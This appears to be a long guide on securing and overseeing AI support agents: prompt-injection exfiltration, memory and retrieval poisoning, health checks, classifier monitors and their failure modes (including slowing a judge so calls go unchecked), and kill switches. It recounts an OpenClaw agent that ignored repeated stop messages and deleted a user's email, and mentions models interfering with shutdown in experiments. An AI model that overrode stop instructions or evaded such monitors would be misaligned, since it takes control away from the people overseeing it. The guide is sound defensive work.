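The most useful restriction is a reply-only rule. The model writes the reply, and a program takes the recipient from the message that started the conversation. The tool has no field for other recipients and can't start a new conversation. The agent therefore can't follow an injected instruction to forward last month's mail to an outside address, like the one in Anthropic's system card. The rule also stops a hijacked agent from sending a fraudulent payment request to every past customer, because it can write only to people who have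 written first.

Email lets a sender specify a separate address for replies. An attacker could forge a real customer's address as the sender and put their own in the reply field, and a simple program would send the answer to the attacker. If the answer contains anything from a customer's records, the program should send it to the address saved with the order, as it should with a passcode.

Some legitimate messages break the rule. The shop may need to ask a courier about a lost parcel or a supplier about a faulty batch of mugs. A short list of approved addresses that only staff can change would cover most of these, and an employee could approve the rest.

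An hourly limit on recipients is cruder but takes less work. The shop receives about 100 messages an hour, so an agent that writes to 500 different addresses in an hour has almost certainly gone wrong. A cap of 150 would allow for busy periods and stop a mass mailing early. It would not stop a single email containing the whole customer list, so the tool should also limit message length and refuse attachments the agent created, unless the shop needs them.

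None of these rules protects against the person who wrote the email. If that person's injection makes the agent include another customer's address, the reply delivers it to them. The remaining defence is to limit the agent to the current conversation and the verified customer's orders, so that it can reveal little beyond what that customer already knows and the shop's own instructions. The reply-only rule and narrow reading access work much better together than either does alone.

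Text the agent writes can also leak private data when staff read it. The agent might write an internal note with a picture whose web address contains private data. When an employee opens the note, the browser requests the picture and sends the data to whoever runs that server. The platform can prevent this by showing notes and drafts as plain text, or by loading pictures only from the shop's own site.

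### What persists between sessions

A fresh container removes the last session's files, but platforms often store other material elsewhere and load it into later sessions. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, for example, discards raw query results when a conversation ends but keeps memory files and summaries of what it learned. These save the agent from having to work out the same problem twice, but they can also carry injected text into later conversations.

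An attacker might email the shop to say that the returns address has changed and ask the agent to remember the new one. If the agent saves this as a fact about the shop, every later customer with a broken mug might send it to the attacker's address. The email could be weeks old by then, and nothing in the later conversations would look suspicious. Anthropic warns that the agent reloads such an injection every time it starts, and expects platforms to need to check stored material with classifiers at the start of each session.

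The *Agent Platform Security Checklist* recommends a separate memory for each agent, so that a poisoned entry in one can't spread to the others. Where agents have to share a memory, it recommends having a filter or a person check each new entry. Separating memories by agent isn't enough for a support desk, because one agent serves every customer of the shop. The platform could also keep a separate memory for each customer, which would confine a false entry to the person who planted it. It could let only staff change facts about the shop. The checklist also advises logging every entry with its session, so that staff can trace a false entry to its source and see which sessions read it.

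An agent doesn't need a memory feature for this to happen. Many support agents search past cases for similar problems and add the best matches to the prompt. An attacker could write a complaint about a broken mug and claim in it that the shop refunds such orders without checks. When the next customer reports a broken mug, the search may return the attacker's message as a precedent. It could also return a genuine message containing someone's home address. The platform can avoid both problems by letting the agent search only staff-written articles and the current customer's own history. If several tenants share an index, the search has to exclude other tenants' material before anything reaches the prompt.

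Malicious prompts can also reach agents through ordinary office tools. After the February 2026 exercise in which Claude Code sent out cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff posted the successful prompt on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so the team added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would show up if an agent picked up the prompt. Similarly, if a shop forwarded a suspicious email to a colleague through the support mailbox, the support agent would receive it a second time.

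Caches cause a simpler kind of leak. To save money, a platform might store the reply to a common question and reuse it when someone asks the same thing again. This works for "What is your returns policy?" but "Where is my order?" has a different answer for each customer. If the cache matches questions only by their wording, the second customer to ask receives the first customer's delivery details, with no attacker involved. The platform should file each stored answer under both the tenant and the customer, and share answers between customers only if they contain no personal data.

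Some platforms have an agent with no tools read the customer's email and pass a few facts to the main agent, which has tools but never reads the email. Anthropic describes this as a way to contain untrusted content, but warns that it can backfire if the main agent trusts the result more because it came from another agent and not from a customer. The risk depends heavily on the format of the result. An order number and a choice from a fixed list, such as "arrived broken", leave almost no room for an instruction, but a free-text summary could repeat the injection word for word, and the main agent might then save it to memory.

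## How does a platform notice that an agent has failed or is doing harm?

A health check is a repeated automatic test of whether a component is running and able to work. Platforms need several, each covering failures that the simpler ones miss, because no single check would catch a crashed server, an expired token and an agent that sends every broken mug to an attacker's address. Such an agent can look healthy because its process is running, its connections work and customers get quick replies.

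| Question | Signal | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the process alive? | Replies to a regular check | The harness has crashed | The agent repeats one step forever |
| Is it ready for work? | A self-test after starting | A new server has no instructions loaded | The mailbox rejects its token |
| Are its connections valid? | A harmless read with the real credential | Someone changed the mailbox password | New mail no longer reaches the agent |
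| Is work progressing? | Age of the oldest unanswered message | One conversation is stuck | Replies are quick but wrong |
| Are the results correct? | Scores for replies, and a comparison with order records | The agent quotes an old returns policy | A polite, well-argued refund goes to an impostor |
| Is the behaviour authorised? | Logged actions compared with rules and past activity | Refunds suddenly triple | Misuse stays small and within the rules |

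### Heartbeats

The simplest check is a heartbeat, in which a monitor sends the harness a short request at fixed intervals and waits for a reply. If it checks every 30 seconds and acts after three missed replies in a row, it detects a dead process in about 60 to 90 seconds, depending on when the process dies between checks. The shop receives two or three emails in that time, and they can wait until the process restarts.

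Waiting for three misses in a row prevents most needless restarts. Suppose lost packets make a healthy harness miss 1% of its checks. With 2,880 checks a day, a monitor that acted on every miss would restart the harness about 29 times a day. If each miss were independent, three in a row would happen about once a year. Real misses tend to come together, because a network fault that loses one packet often loses the next, so false alarms would be more frequent than that.

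A heartbeat cannot detect an agent that is stuck in a loop but still answers checks. The code that replies to the monitor usually runs separately from the code that calls the model, so the replies continue while the agent repeats the same order lookup. Adding the time of the last completed step to each reply would reveal a frozen agent, but not a looping one, which still completes steps.

### Ready and connected

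AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes liveness checks, local health checks and dependency health checks. Amazon's basic status checks are liveness checks. They don't monitor a server's software or file system, or whether the server can reach the outside systems it depends on.

Combining everything in one check is risky because Amazon's service can automatically replace servers that fail it. If the check included the shop's order database, a database outage would make every server fail at once, and the platform might replace them all without fixing anything. It makes more sense to restart a harness that doesn't respond, send mail to a harness only after it has loaded the shop's instructions, and send an alert when an outside system is down.

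The platform can test a connection by using the stored credential for something harmless, such as reading one message. This catches a common problem: Google revokes mail tokens after a password change, so a routine change at the shop cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox until someone signs in again. Retrying won't restore access, so the platform has to notify the shop, preferably at an address other than the mailbox the agent can no longer open.

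An agent with a valid token can still stop receiving updates about new mail. A platform can ask Gmail to watch a mailbox and announce each change, but according to Google's *Push Notifications*, it must renew the watch at least every seven days or the updates stop. If the renewal program fails, the agent will eventually receive no updates, even though a test read of the mailbox still succeeds. Google recommends renewing daily and returns an expiry time with each renewal. With daily renewal, the time remaining should never fall much below six days, so an alert at five days would leave five days to fix the problem before updates stop.

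### Is the work moving?

Queue age is how long the oldest unanswered message has waited. It is usually a better signal than the number of waiting messages. Forty emails after a newsletter may clear within minutes, but one email waiting for an hour suggests something is stuck. If the agent normally replies in two minutes, an alert at fifteen minutes would catch the loop that the heartbeat missed.

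But queue age still looks healthy when a mailbox watch lapses, because new messages stop reaching the queue and an empty queue has no oldest message. The platform should monitor arrivals as well. The shop normally receives about 17 messages every ten minutes, so ten minutes without any would be suspicious. A shop with quiet nights would need a looser rule.

A platform can also test the whole path by emailing the support address about a dummy order and timing the reply. The test needs careful setup, because Intercom says Fin may not answer test emails from an address that isn't registered as a teammate's.

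Salesforce's *Agentforce Studio’s New Health Monitoring Tool Aims to Catch ‘Silent Failures’* announced a closed beta of a monitoring tool for AI agents, including customer service agents. Salesforce's customers had been learning about failures from support tickets and angry emails. The tool tracks error rate, response time and the share of sessions the agent hands to a person, in five-minute intervals. Customers set their own thresholds and receive alerts by email, at least 30 minutes apart by default. Salesforce collects agent data only after a customer turns on session tracing, so a shop that does this after an incident has no earlier data to examine.

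Short measurement intervals suit large companies better than small ones. The shop receives about eight messages in five minutes, so one failure produces an error rate of 12%, and a 10% threshold would trigger an alert for every isolated error. A company with 10,000 messages an hour would need more than 80 failures in five minutes to reach that threshold. The shop could measure over an hour instead, or send an alert only after three failures in a row.

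### Retries, circuit breakers and spending limits

If an order lookup fails during one of Fin's multi-step Procedures, Fin doesn't retry it, so Intercom advises businesses to write a fallback, such as telling Fin to apologise and pass the customer to a person. A Procedure can also branch on the status code, which lets it treat a missing order (404) differently from a server error (500). Intercom's Workflows, which follow fixed paths, can branch only on whether the call succeeded.

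The status code also helps a platform decide whether to retry. A server error may be temporary, so a second attempt is reasonable, but a 401 requires a new token because the same one will be rejected again. Retries can also multiply when several components repeat the same request. If the model requests a lookup three times, the harness tries each request three times, and the network software tries each of those three times, one email can cause 27 calls to a database that is already failing. A platform can avoid this by letting only one component retry, with a fixed limit.

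A circuit breaker is a rule that suspends an operation automatically when errors, spending or volume pass a limit. For the shop's order lookup, it could work like this:

1. The harness passes lookups through and counts consecutive failures.
2. After five failures, it stops calling the order system. It immediately returns an "unavailable" result to the model, and the agent tells customers that a person will reply.
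3. A minute later it lets one lookup through. If that succeeds, normal service resumes. If not, the harness waits another minute.

This gives the database time to recover and saves customers from waiting for a timeout. It doesn't help when an order system returns a blank record for every lookup, because each of those calls counts as a success.

Spending limits can catch loops, and they do so much sooner when they apply to each session rather than to the whole service. Suppose a shop's agent answers 100 emails an hour, and each email takes three model calls at 2 cents each. The shop spends 6 dollars an hour. A looping session that makes a call every five seconds adds 14.40 dollars an hour. A daily limit of 300 dollars for the whole service would take nearly 15 hours to stop the loop, and would also cut off every other customer. A limit of one dollar per session would stop it after 50 calls,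 or about four minutes.

Notion's *Disable or re-enable an agent in a space* lists real rules of this kind. Notion sells workspace software with general office agents, and its interface can return 15 reasons for pausing an agent. They include a run limit, a failure limit, an unavailable tool, "runaway" credit usage, credit limits for the agent and for the whole workspace, an internal error and a need for review. Several others record that a person or Notion itself turned the agent off. Most of the automatic reasons concern volume, cost or failed operations. Only the need for review might cover an agent that finished its work but got it wrong, and Notion's page doesn't define that reason.

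Notion also reports separately whether an administrator has enabled an agent and whether the agent will run. A single "active" label would hide cases where an enabled agent is paused because the workspace has run out of credit. Changing an agent's spending limit through Notion's interface can resume the agent if it was on hold for runaway usage, so an administrator who raises the limit to clear a warning might restart the loop that caused it.

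Usage limits can also cause outages. Fin may stop responding once it reaches the workspace's usage limit, and Intercom says Fin may pass customers to staff unnecessarily when it reaches the resolution limit. If a shop reaches a limit during a busy week before Christmas, the result could look like a technical fault. An alert at 80% of the limit would give the shop time to raise the limit.

### Finding the part that failed

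Checking each part of a platform separately helps engineers tell faults apart. When containers got stuck on Anthropic's first hosted platform, its engineers couldn't tell one fault from another because all they could see of a container was the stream of events it sent out. Moving the harness outside the container partly solved this, because a dead container now causes a failed tool call.

Keeping the log outside both the harness and the sandbox also helps engineers narrow down a fault, because they can read the log without opening a container that holds customers' data. If the last entry is a tool request, the tool or the sandbox has probably failed. If it is a tool result, the harness or the model service is more likely at fault. Repeated, near-identical entries suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop.

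A replacement harness can resume from the last log entry, but that entry may not show whether an action was completed. If the original harness crashes after the payment service has sent 18 dollars but before the result is logged, the log ends with a refund request, and the new harness can't determine whether the customer has the money. It can safely repeat the request only if refunds are idempotent.

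The log is also evidence, so nobody should be able to rewrite it unnoticed. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the security company contains its own agents, many of which carry out simulated attacks. A supervisor process outside the sandbox keeps a chained log to which it can only add entries. In a typical chain, each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry therefore changes its hash and every later one. Someone who controls the supervisor could still recompute the whole chain, so the platform should regularly copy the latest hash to another system.

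### Checking the results

A log of completed steps doesn't show whether customers got correct answers. Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts* describes a monitor that scores an agent's live work and sends an alert when the score falls below a threshold. Google warns that quality can drop even if the model stays the same, for example because users' behaviour changes. If the shop started selling glassware, an agent with instructions written for mugs might give worse answers.

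MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration business, offers a policy that has a separate model evaluate each completed response. If the evaluation exceeds a time limit, ten seconds by default, the response gets no verdict and the policy logs a warning. Companies using the policy should count missing verdicts as well as bad ones, because otherwise they would mistake a broken evaluator for a run of good answers.

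A model that reads only the conversation can detect a rude reply or a breach of the returns policy, but it can't check whether an order belongs to the person writing. That requires a program that compares the agent's work with independent records. Each night, the program could match every refund in the payment service to a logged request, a verified customer and an order. It could also look for replies that promised a refund the payment service never issued.

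Some failures make an agent's statistics look better. Intercom says that Fin may treat a message such as "thank you for escalating this issue" as confirmation that the problem is solved, and close the conversation instead of passing it to a person. That would lower the share of conversations recorded as needing staff. Reading a random sample of closed conversations, and all those that customers reopen, would reveal the error.

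### Comparing behaviour with a baseline

To detect harm, a platform needs a record of the agent's actions as well as its text. For the shop, each entry in the action log should show the time, session, verified customer, tool, exact order number and amount, result, and which email the agent was answering.

With enough entries, the platform can work out what is normal. Microsoft does this for agents with an identity in Entra, its sign-in service. It flags an agent that accesses unfamiliar resources, signs in far more often than usual, or tries and fails to reach something it isn't authorised to use. Narrow permissions make hijacked agents easier to detect, because an agent that is allowed to do everything never triggers the last of these flags. Microsoft's documentation lists all these detections as offline, so a platform can't rely on them to stop an action in progress.

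A baseline works best against sudden changes. If one message in five leads to a refund, the shop's agent makes about 20 refunds an hour. Chance alone would typically move that number by four or five (the square root of 20), so an alert might start at 34. A hijacked agent that added five 50-dollar refunds an hour would stay well below that threshold and cost the shop up to 6,000 dollars a day. The 120 extra refunds would stand out in the daily total, which is normally about 480 and typically varies by about 22, but only after most of the day's losses. Real sales vary more than this calculation assumes, and a promotion or a faulty batch of mugs could raise refunds as much as an attacker could.

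Error rates are little use for detecting this kind of harm. The Instagram thefts continued for more than six weeks, and each reset link the tool sent to a hacker presumably counted as a completed request rather than an error.

### A second model as judge

Some platforms have another model or service check each action before it runs. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an organisation can connect an outside detection service. Before each tool call, Microsoft sends this service the recent conversation, earlier tool results, the proposed inputs and the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool. The service returns "allow" or "block". If it doesn't respond within one second, the call goes ahead, unless an administrator has changed the default to block. An attacker who slowed the service, perhaps with very long messages, might get calls through unchecked.

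The shop would probably want different settings for different tools. When the judge is down, letting an order lookup through keeps customers happy at little risk, but a change to an account's email address can wait until the judge is back up.

Monitoring can also fail while blocking still works. If an administrator hasn't connected the Microsoft 365 connector, Microsoft Defender continues to block suspicious actions, but no alerts about them appear in its portal. A shop might take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. Triggering a harmless test alert every week would show whether anyone receives it.

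The best published measurements come from coding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that catches about 83% of overeager actions, those in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, first checks each action. It flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but let more overeager actions through. The detection rate was measured on only 52 overeager actions, all from real sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

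Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier failed to block. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Claude Code stops the model and refers the decision to a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment comparing the classifier with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one planted dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Even so, the gap is large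 enough to count against having shop staff approve every refund.

Unlike Microsoft's design, auto mode has the classifier judge the proposed action using the user's messages, without seeing the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic withholds these so that a hijacked agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and so that injected text in a tool result never reaches it.

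That choice doesn't transfer easily to customer support. A programmer's message is good evidence of what the programmer wants done to their own files. In a support conversation, the user is whoever emailed the shop, so an impostor's request for store credit would seem to authorise the credit. A judge for the shop's agent would need the refund policy and the result of the identity check, which both come from outside the conversation.

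### Twenty-four false alarms a day

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if harm is rare. The shop handles 2,400 messages a day. Suppose that two of them lead to harmful runs, and that the detector catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- True alerts: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 a day
- False alerts: 2,398 × 0.01 ≈ 24 a day

Only about one alert in sixteen is real, and the detector still misses a harmful run every two or three days. If each alert takes three minutes to check, the shop spends well over an hour a day on them. Two harmful runs a day is a high rate. With one a month, there would be 900 false alerts for every true one, and an employee could check alerts for weeks without finding a real one.

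The assumed 1% is not especially pessimistic. Auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate applies to each action, so if an email takes three actions, about 1.2% of harmless emails would cause a false alarm.

A second check on the flagged runs helps more than a slightly better detector. If the second check recognises 90% of the harmful runs and clears 95% of the harmless ones, the shop gets about 1.4 true alerts and 1.2 false ones. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two models that read the same email may well make the same mistake, so pairing a model with a rule based on order records would be better.

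The harm from a false alarm also depends on what it triggers. When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way, so the mistake adds one retry. At the shop, the platform could delay a flagged refund for an hour with little harm, but shutting down the agent 24 times a day would make it useless.

### MuleSoft's rogue agent detection

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* documents a commercial version of this kind of monitoring. It runs on a gateway between a company's agents and the models they call, and only on gateways that customers manage themselves. The process has four steps:

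1. The agent presents a JSON Web Token, a signed piece of text containing claims about who is calling. The gateway verifies it.
2. The detection policy reads the agent's identity from one of these claims. It reads the person the agent is acting for from another, but only for the record.
3. The policy compares the traffic with the customer's rules. Three types have a built-in definition: leaks of personal data, privilege escalation (gaining more access than intended) and prompt injection. For anything else, the customer writes a description of what to look for.
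4. When something matches, the policy flags the agent, and a person decides what to do.

If the customer adds no rules, the policy forwards every request and detects nothing. A custom rule without a description also has no effect. In either case the policy is still in place on the gateway, so someone could easily assume it works.

If a support platform gave all its tenants' agents the same identity, a flag wouldn't show which tenant had the problem. MuleSoft asks customers to register each agent under its own name and ID. Traffic that reaches a model by another route doesn't pass through the policy.

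To avoid flooding staff, the policy waits before repeating an alert for the same agent, type of anomaly and verdict. The default wait is an hour and the minimum is 60 seconds. This works poorly for a support desk, where one agent serves every customer, because a false alarm about one customer can suppress a real alert about another. Suppose the shop's 24 daily false alarms all came from the prompt injection rule. An hour of silence would follow each alert, then on average another hour would pass before the next false alarm. A real injection would have about an even chance of falling in a silent hour and causing no new alert. A shorter wait would reduce this risk but produce more alerts.

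In its product announcement, *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise*, MuleSoft also promises to detect sudden spending, misused credentials and runaway request loops, but none of these is among the three built-in types in the setup guide. A customer could describe a loop in a custom rule, but a plain counter would detect one more reliably.

### When everything looks normal

Microsoft (2026) observes that an attacker who influences an agent's plan can cause harm without exceeding the agent's permissions, which makes the harm difficult for traditional controls to detect. For example, an email containing injected instructions could cause the shop's agent to refund an order that arrived intact. The log would show a valid token, a permitted tool, an amount under 50 dollars and a successful result, just as it would for a legitimate refund.

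Anthropic goes further, saying that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, there is "no after-the-fact signal to find". This is true if the log records only tool calls. If it also keeps the text that the agent read, an investigator can find the injected instruction, but only if they know which of 2,400 conversations to open. A customer's complaint or a mismatch in the nightly comparison might point to the right one. Anthropic's answer is to inspect tool results before the agent's model reads them. A small, fast model can do this. For a support agent, the same inspection should cover incoming email.

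Isolation can also make harm harder to detect. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained the agent also blocked the monitoring software, which could detect only a single opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

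The shop is in a weaker position because its agent runs on the platform's servers, where the shop has no security software, so it depends on the logs the platform chooses to share. The platform could install a monitor inside each sandbox, but code that took over the sandbox might disable it. A monitor at the network proxy is safer from tampering and works in real time. It can record every destination and the amount of data sent there, but not what the program inside the sandbox was doing.

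## What does a kill switch actually stop?

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an AI agent had deleted her email while she was telling it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. Her post drew nearly 10 million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

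Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Yue said the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction.

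Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes the accompanying screenshot. At 6:01 pm Yue wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". It had deleted hundreds of emails by the time Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

### A request and a control

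Yue's messages apparently reached the model as ordinary text, so they could stop the agent only if the model complied. Killing the processes worked regardless of what the model did. A kill switch needs to work without the model's cooperation, because people usually use one when the agent is already ignoring its instructions. In experiments, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

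OpenClaw did have a stop command in its chat. Readers told Yue that its code recognises a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, but none of her three messages was just that word. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" in a version whose number is the date of the day after her post, without mentioning her case. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages as stop phrases.

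The list of stop phrases is still fragile. It doesn't include "Stop deleting my emails", and by default OpenClaw passes any message that isn't on the list to the model, which reads it at its next step. If the agent has started a program in the background, the user should ask the agent to kill it, according to the guide, so that stop also depends on the model. A support desk that recognised stop phrases in its mailbox would have the opposite problem, because a customer could shut down the agent with an email that said only "please stop".

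The person who notices the problem has to be able to reach the switch, which Yue couldn't do from her phone, and the agent must not be able to reach it. Civic, whose service connects agents to tools such as Gmail, keeps revocation out of the interface that agents call. Its *Revocation and Kill Switch* explains that a hijacked agent could otherwise remove its own restrictions or prevent its owner from revoking its access.

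Compaction can affect a support agent too. If the shop's instructions tell the agent to get a person's approval before refunding more than 50 dollars, compacting a long thread might remove that instruction from the prompt. If the refund tool itself waits for approval, the safeguard doesn't depend on the prompt. Yue's agent apologised and wrote a new rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware notes that such a file survives compaction, but the model may still not follow a rule in it.

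### Where a stop can act

A platform can stop an agent at several points between the incoming email and the outside system. Each has different effects at the shop:

| Where the stop acts | What ends | What can continue | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work | New emails no longer reach the agent | Conversations already under way | Staff, who have to answer the new mail |
| One tool | One operation, such as refunds | Lookups, emails and every other operation | Customers owed a refund |
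| One session | One conversation | A new session started by the same attacker | One customer |
| The process | The harness and all the sessions it runs | Jobs it passed to other programs | Other tenants, if their agents share the process |
| Access to the model | The agent's ability to choose new steps | Programs and requests already started | Any agent with the same identity |
| The credentials | Access to an outside system, including a thief's | Access to all other systems | Every program that uses the same credential |
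| The whole tenant | All the shop's agents | Copied tokens, unless someone revokes them | All the shop's customers and staff who rely on its agents |

In *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026), ServiceNow vice president Bhakti Pitre argues that a kill switch "is not just a button". Pitre would pause and investigate an agent that has stopped producing results, but would shut down one that is allowed to give 10% discounts and gives 100% after a prompt injection.

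If a shop's agent is refunding the wrong people because the refund policy is out of date, switching off the refund tool stops the wrong refunds, and the agent can still tell customers where their parcels are. Switching off that tool isn't enough if the cause is a prompt injection, because the agent could still email someone's home address to a stranger. Stopping one session makes sense when the agent is stuck in a loop in one conversation, but it does little against an attacker, who can send the same email again.

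MintMCP sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools, and its *Operational controls* describes switches that range from one tool to a whole organisation. When an administrator disables one tool, it disappears from the agent's list, and the gateway rejects any later call to it. The broadest switch rejects every tool call in the organisation, from people as well as agents. The administrator's pages and the logs keep working, so staff can investigate and turn the gateway back on. Other organisations on the same service are unaffected. The switch doesn't stop the harness, though, so an agent might keep retrying the rejected calls and running up model charges.

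### Intercom and ServiceNow

Intercom tells administrators to disable Fin in three steps: turn it off for each channel, remove it from all active Workflows, and disable any live Procedures that use it. After the first step, the marks beside chat and email turn from green to yellow, but Intercom warns that Fin can still engage with customers through active Workflows, data connectors and Procedures. An employee in a hurry could easily take the yellow marks to mean that Fin had stopped.

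The shop can also stop Fin without changing anything in Intercom, by having its own order system refuse Fin's requests. To do this, the shop has to disable the account behind the token, because if it only cancels the token, Intercom may fetch a new one.

ServiceNow, whose software handles service requests inside large companies, demonstrated an "AI Kill Switch" at its conference in May. The feature was still a month or two from release when a post on ServiceNow's community site, written for customers who couldn't wait, listed ways to stop an agent with the existing controls:

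1. A user opens the panel that shows the running workflow and chooses Cancel. This doesn't require an administrator.
2. If the agent is stuck, an administrator finds its job in the list of active transactions and terminates it.
3. The administrator opens the table of execution plans, which records each run, and cancels any still marked "In Progress".
4. To keep the agent from starting again, the administrator deactivates its trigger, the event that sets it off.
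5. The administrator also switches the agent's status to Off, which blocks new runs.

The first three steps end work that is already running, and the last two prevent new work. Only switching the status to Off could leave a harmful run going, and if the run is cancelled but the trigger stays active, another might start a minute later.

### Okta

Okta, an identity company, issues the tokens that agents use to reach other systems. Its kill switch requires an administrator to disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues the tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but according to Okta's support article, existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Disabling the authorization server would presumably also cut off any other program that gets its tokens there.

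Nothing triggers the switch automatically. The support article says automatic triggers are on Okta's roadmap and advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and a written procedure.

Okta's marketing is less careful. A datasheet, Okta (2026), calls manual deactivation an "instant kill switch" for new token requests and future authorisations. This is accurate but easy to misread, because it doesn't cover tokens the agent already holds. Okta's product page promises "containment across every system", but an agent that still holds a valid token isn't contained in that sense.

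Agents that send their requests through Okta's Agent Gateway are an exception. Deactivating one of these agents also blocks requests that carry unexpired tokens, according to Okta's guide to status types. The gateway can block them because every request passes through it, whereas an authorization server is no longer involved once it has issued a token. Deactivation can therefore take effect immediately or up to a full token lifetime later, depending on whether the agent uses the gateway.

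### MuleSoft

MuleSoft's kill switch cuts an agent off from its model. It works with the detection policy on the company's gateways. When staff quarantine a flagged agent, the Agent Kill Switch policy blocks that agent's identity at each model proxy, the point that requests to a model pass through. The audit log records who acted and when, and staff can undo a quarantine in seconds.

According to MuleSoft's setup guide, the switch works only on self-managed gateways, as does the detection policy. Administrators have to apply the switch to each model proxy separately, and it has no effect at any they miss. The switch and the detection policy must also read the agent's identity from the same field of its token, or the switch may block a different identity from the one the detector flagged. Administrators can type in identities to block, but the match is exact, so the switch won't block an agent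 if its identity is mistyped.

MuleSoft's blog post announcing the switch describes blocking an agent at every model proxy at once, which is true for a customer who has put the policy on all of them. It also describes preventing neighbouring agents from accepting the blocked agent's requests. The post lists stops for a single request, a session, an agent or a whole tenant, whereas the setup guide explains only how to quarantine an agent. A shop choosing a platform should rely on the setup guide and ask for a demonstration of anything that appears only in the announcement.

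Even if a kill switch blocks every call to the model, programs the agent has already started can keep running. For example, if the agent wrote a program that emails customers one by one, and that program is already running in a sandbox with network access, it can send the remaining emails without the model.

### Ninety-one minutes or thirty-one

Suppose the shop's agent starts giving refunds to the wrong people. A monitor takes 10 minutes to detect this, and staff take 20 to decide what to do. They disable the agent's identity, and the change takes 1 minute to reach every server. The agent renewed its access token just before that, so it has up to 60 minutes left. At 100 messages an hour:

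- Without revocation: 10 + 20 + 1 + 60 = 91 minutes, or about 152 messages
- With revocation: 10 + 20 + 1 = 31 minutes, or about 52 messages

If every message led to a 50-dollar refund, the shop would lose 7,600 dollars in the first case and 2,600 in the second. A daily refund cap of 500 dollars in the order system would limit the loss more than either.

The extra hour is harmless if the platform has stopped the harness and every program it started, and nobody has copied the token. The 91-minute figure applies to a stop that disables the agent's identity but leaves its harness running, as Okta's three steps could do with an agent that another company hosts.

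Sixty minutes is also the worst case. If the agent renewed its token at a random time, the token has 30 minutes left on average, which brings the total to 61 minutes and about 102 messages. With a five-minute token, the shortest lifetime Okta allows, the total would be at most 36 minutes, or 60 messages, even if nobody revoked anything.

Some services verify a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. Before relying on the 31 minutes, the platform should revoke a test token and see whether the order system rejects it.

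If the agent uses a credential broker, the platform can block the agent's requests there. The token's lifetime then matters only if someone has stolen the token from the broker.

### What a stop leaves behind

Killing a program doesn't cancel the requests it has already sent. If staff kill the harness half a second after it sends a refund request to the payment service, the service will probably still pay. MintMCP's switch makes existing sessions fail on their next request, which implies that a request already in progress may finish. After using a kill switch, as after a crash, staff have to check with the payment service whether it sent the money.

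Stopping the agent may also leave work waiting elsewhere. If the agent has scheduled a follow-up email for the next morning, a separate scheduling program will send it whether or not the agent is running. OpenClaw can also start sub-agents, which work on parts of a task, and its stop commands differ in how many of these they stop. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that typing "/stop" in the chat cancels the session's work, its queue and its active sub-agents. "chat.abort", one of the commands that other programs use, leaves the sub-agents running unless the call specifies the run to cancel. OpenClaw reports how many sub-agents it failed to stop, which is more useful than a plain confirmation.

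Automatic restarts can undo a stop. A heartbeat monitor that replaces dead processes can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. If an employee kills the shop's harness, the monitor may start a new one within about 90 seconds, and the work will resume. OpenClaw also resumes recently interrupted sub-agents after a restart, even if someone killed the main process. If an agent like Yue's gave the deletions to a sub-agent today, killing every process on the Mac mini might stop them only until OpenClaw next started.

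To prevent this, the platform can store the agent's stopped status outside the harness. Every harness, scheduler and restart program checks that status before doing any work, and only a person can change it back. If any of them can't read the status, it should treat the agent as stopped.

Switching off an agent does not stop a thief who has copied its token. In the Drift theft, the intruders used stolen tokens from their own servers, so switching off the chatbot alone would not have stopped them. The token must be revoked at the service that accepts it. Civic warns that revoking a connection in its product stops the agent's calls through Civic but does not remove the permission at the provider, such as Google. The user has to cancel that separately.

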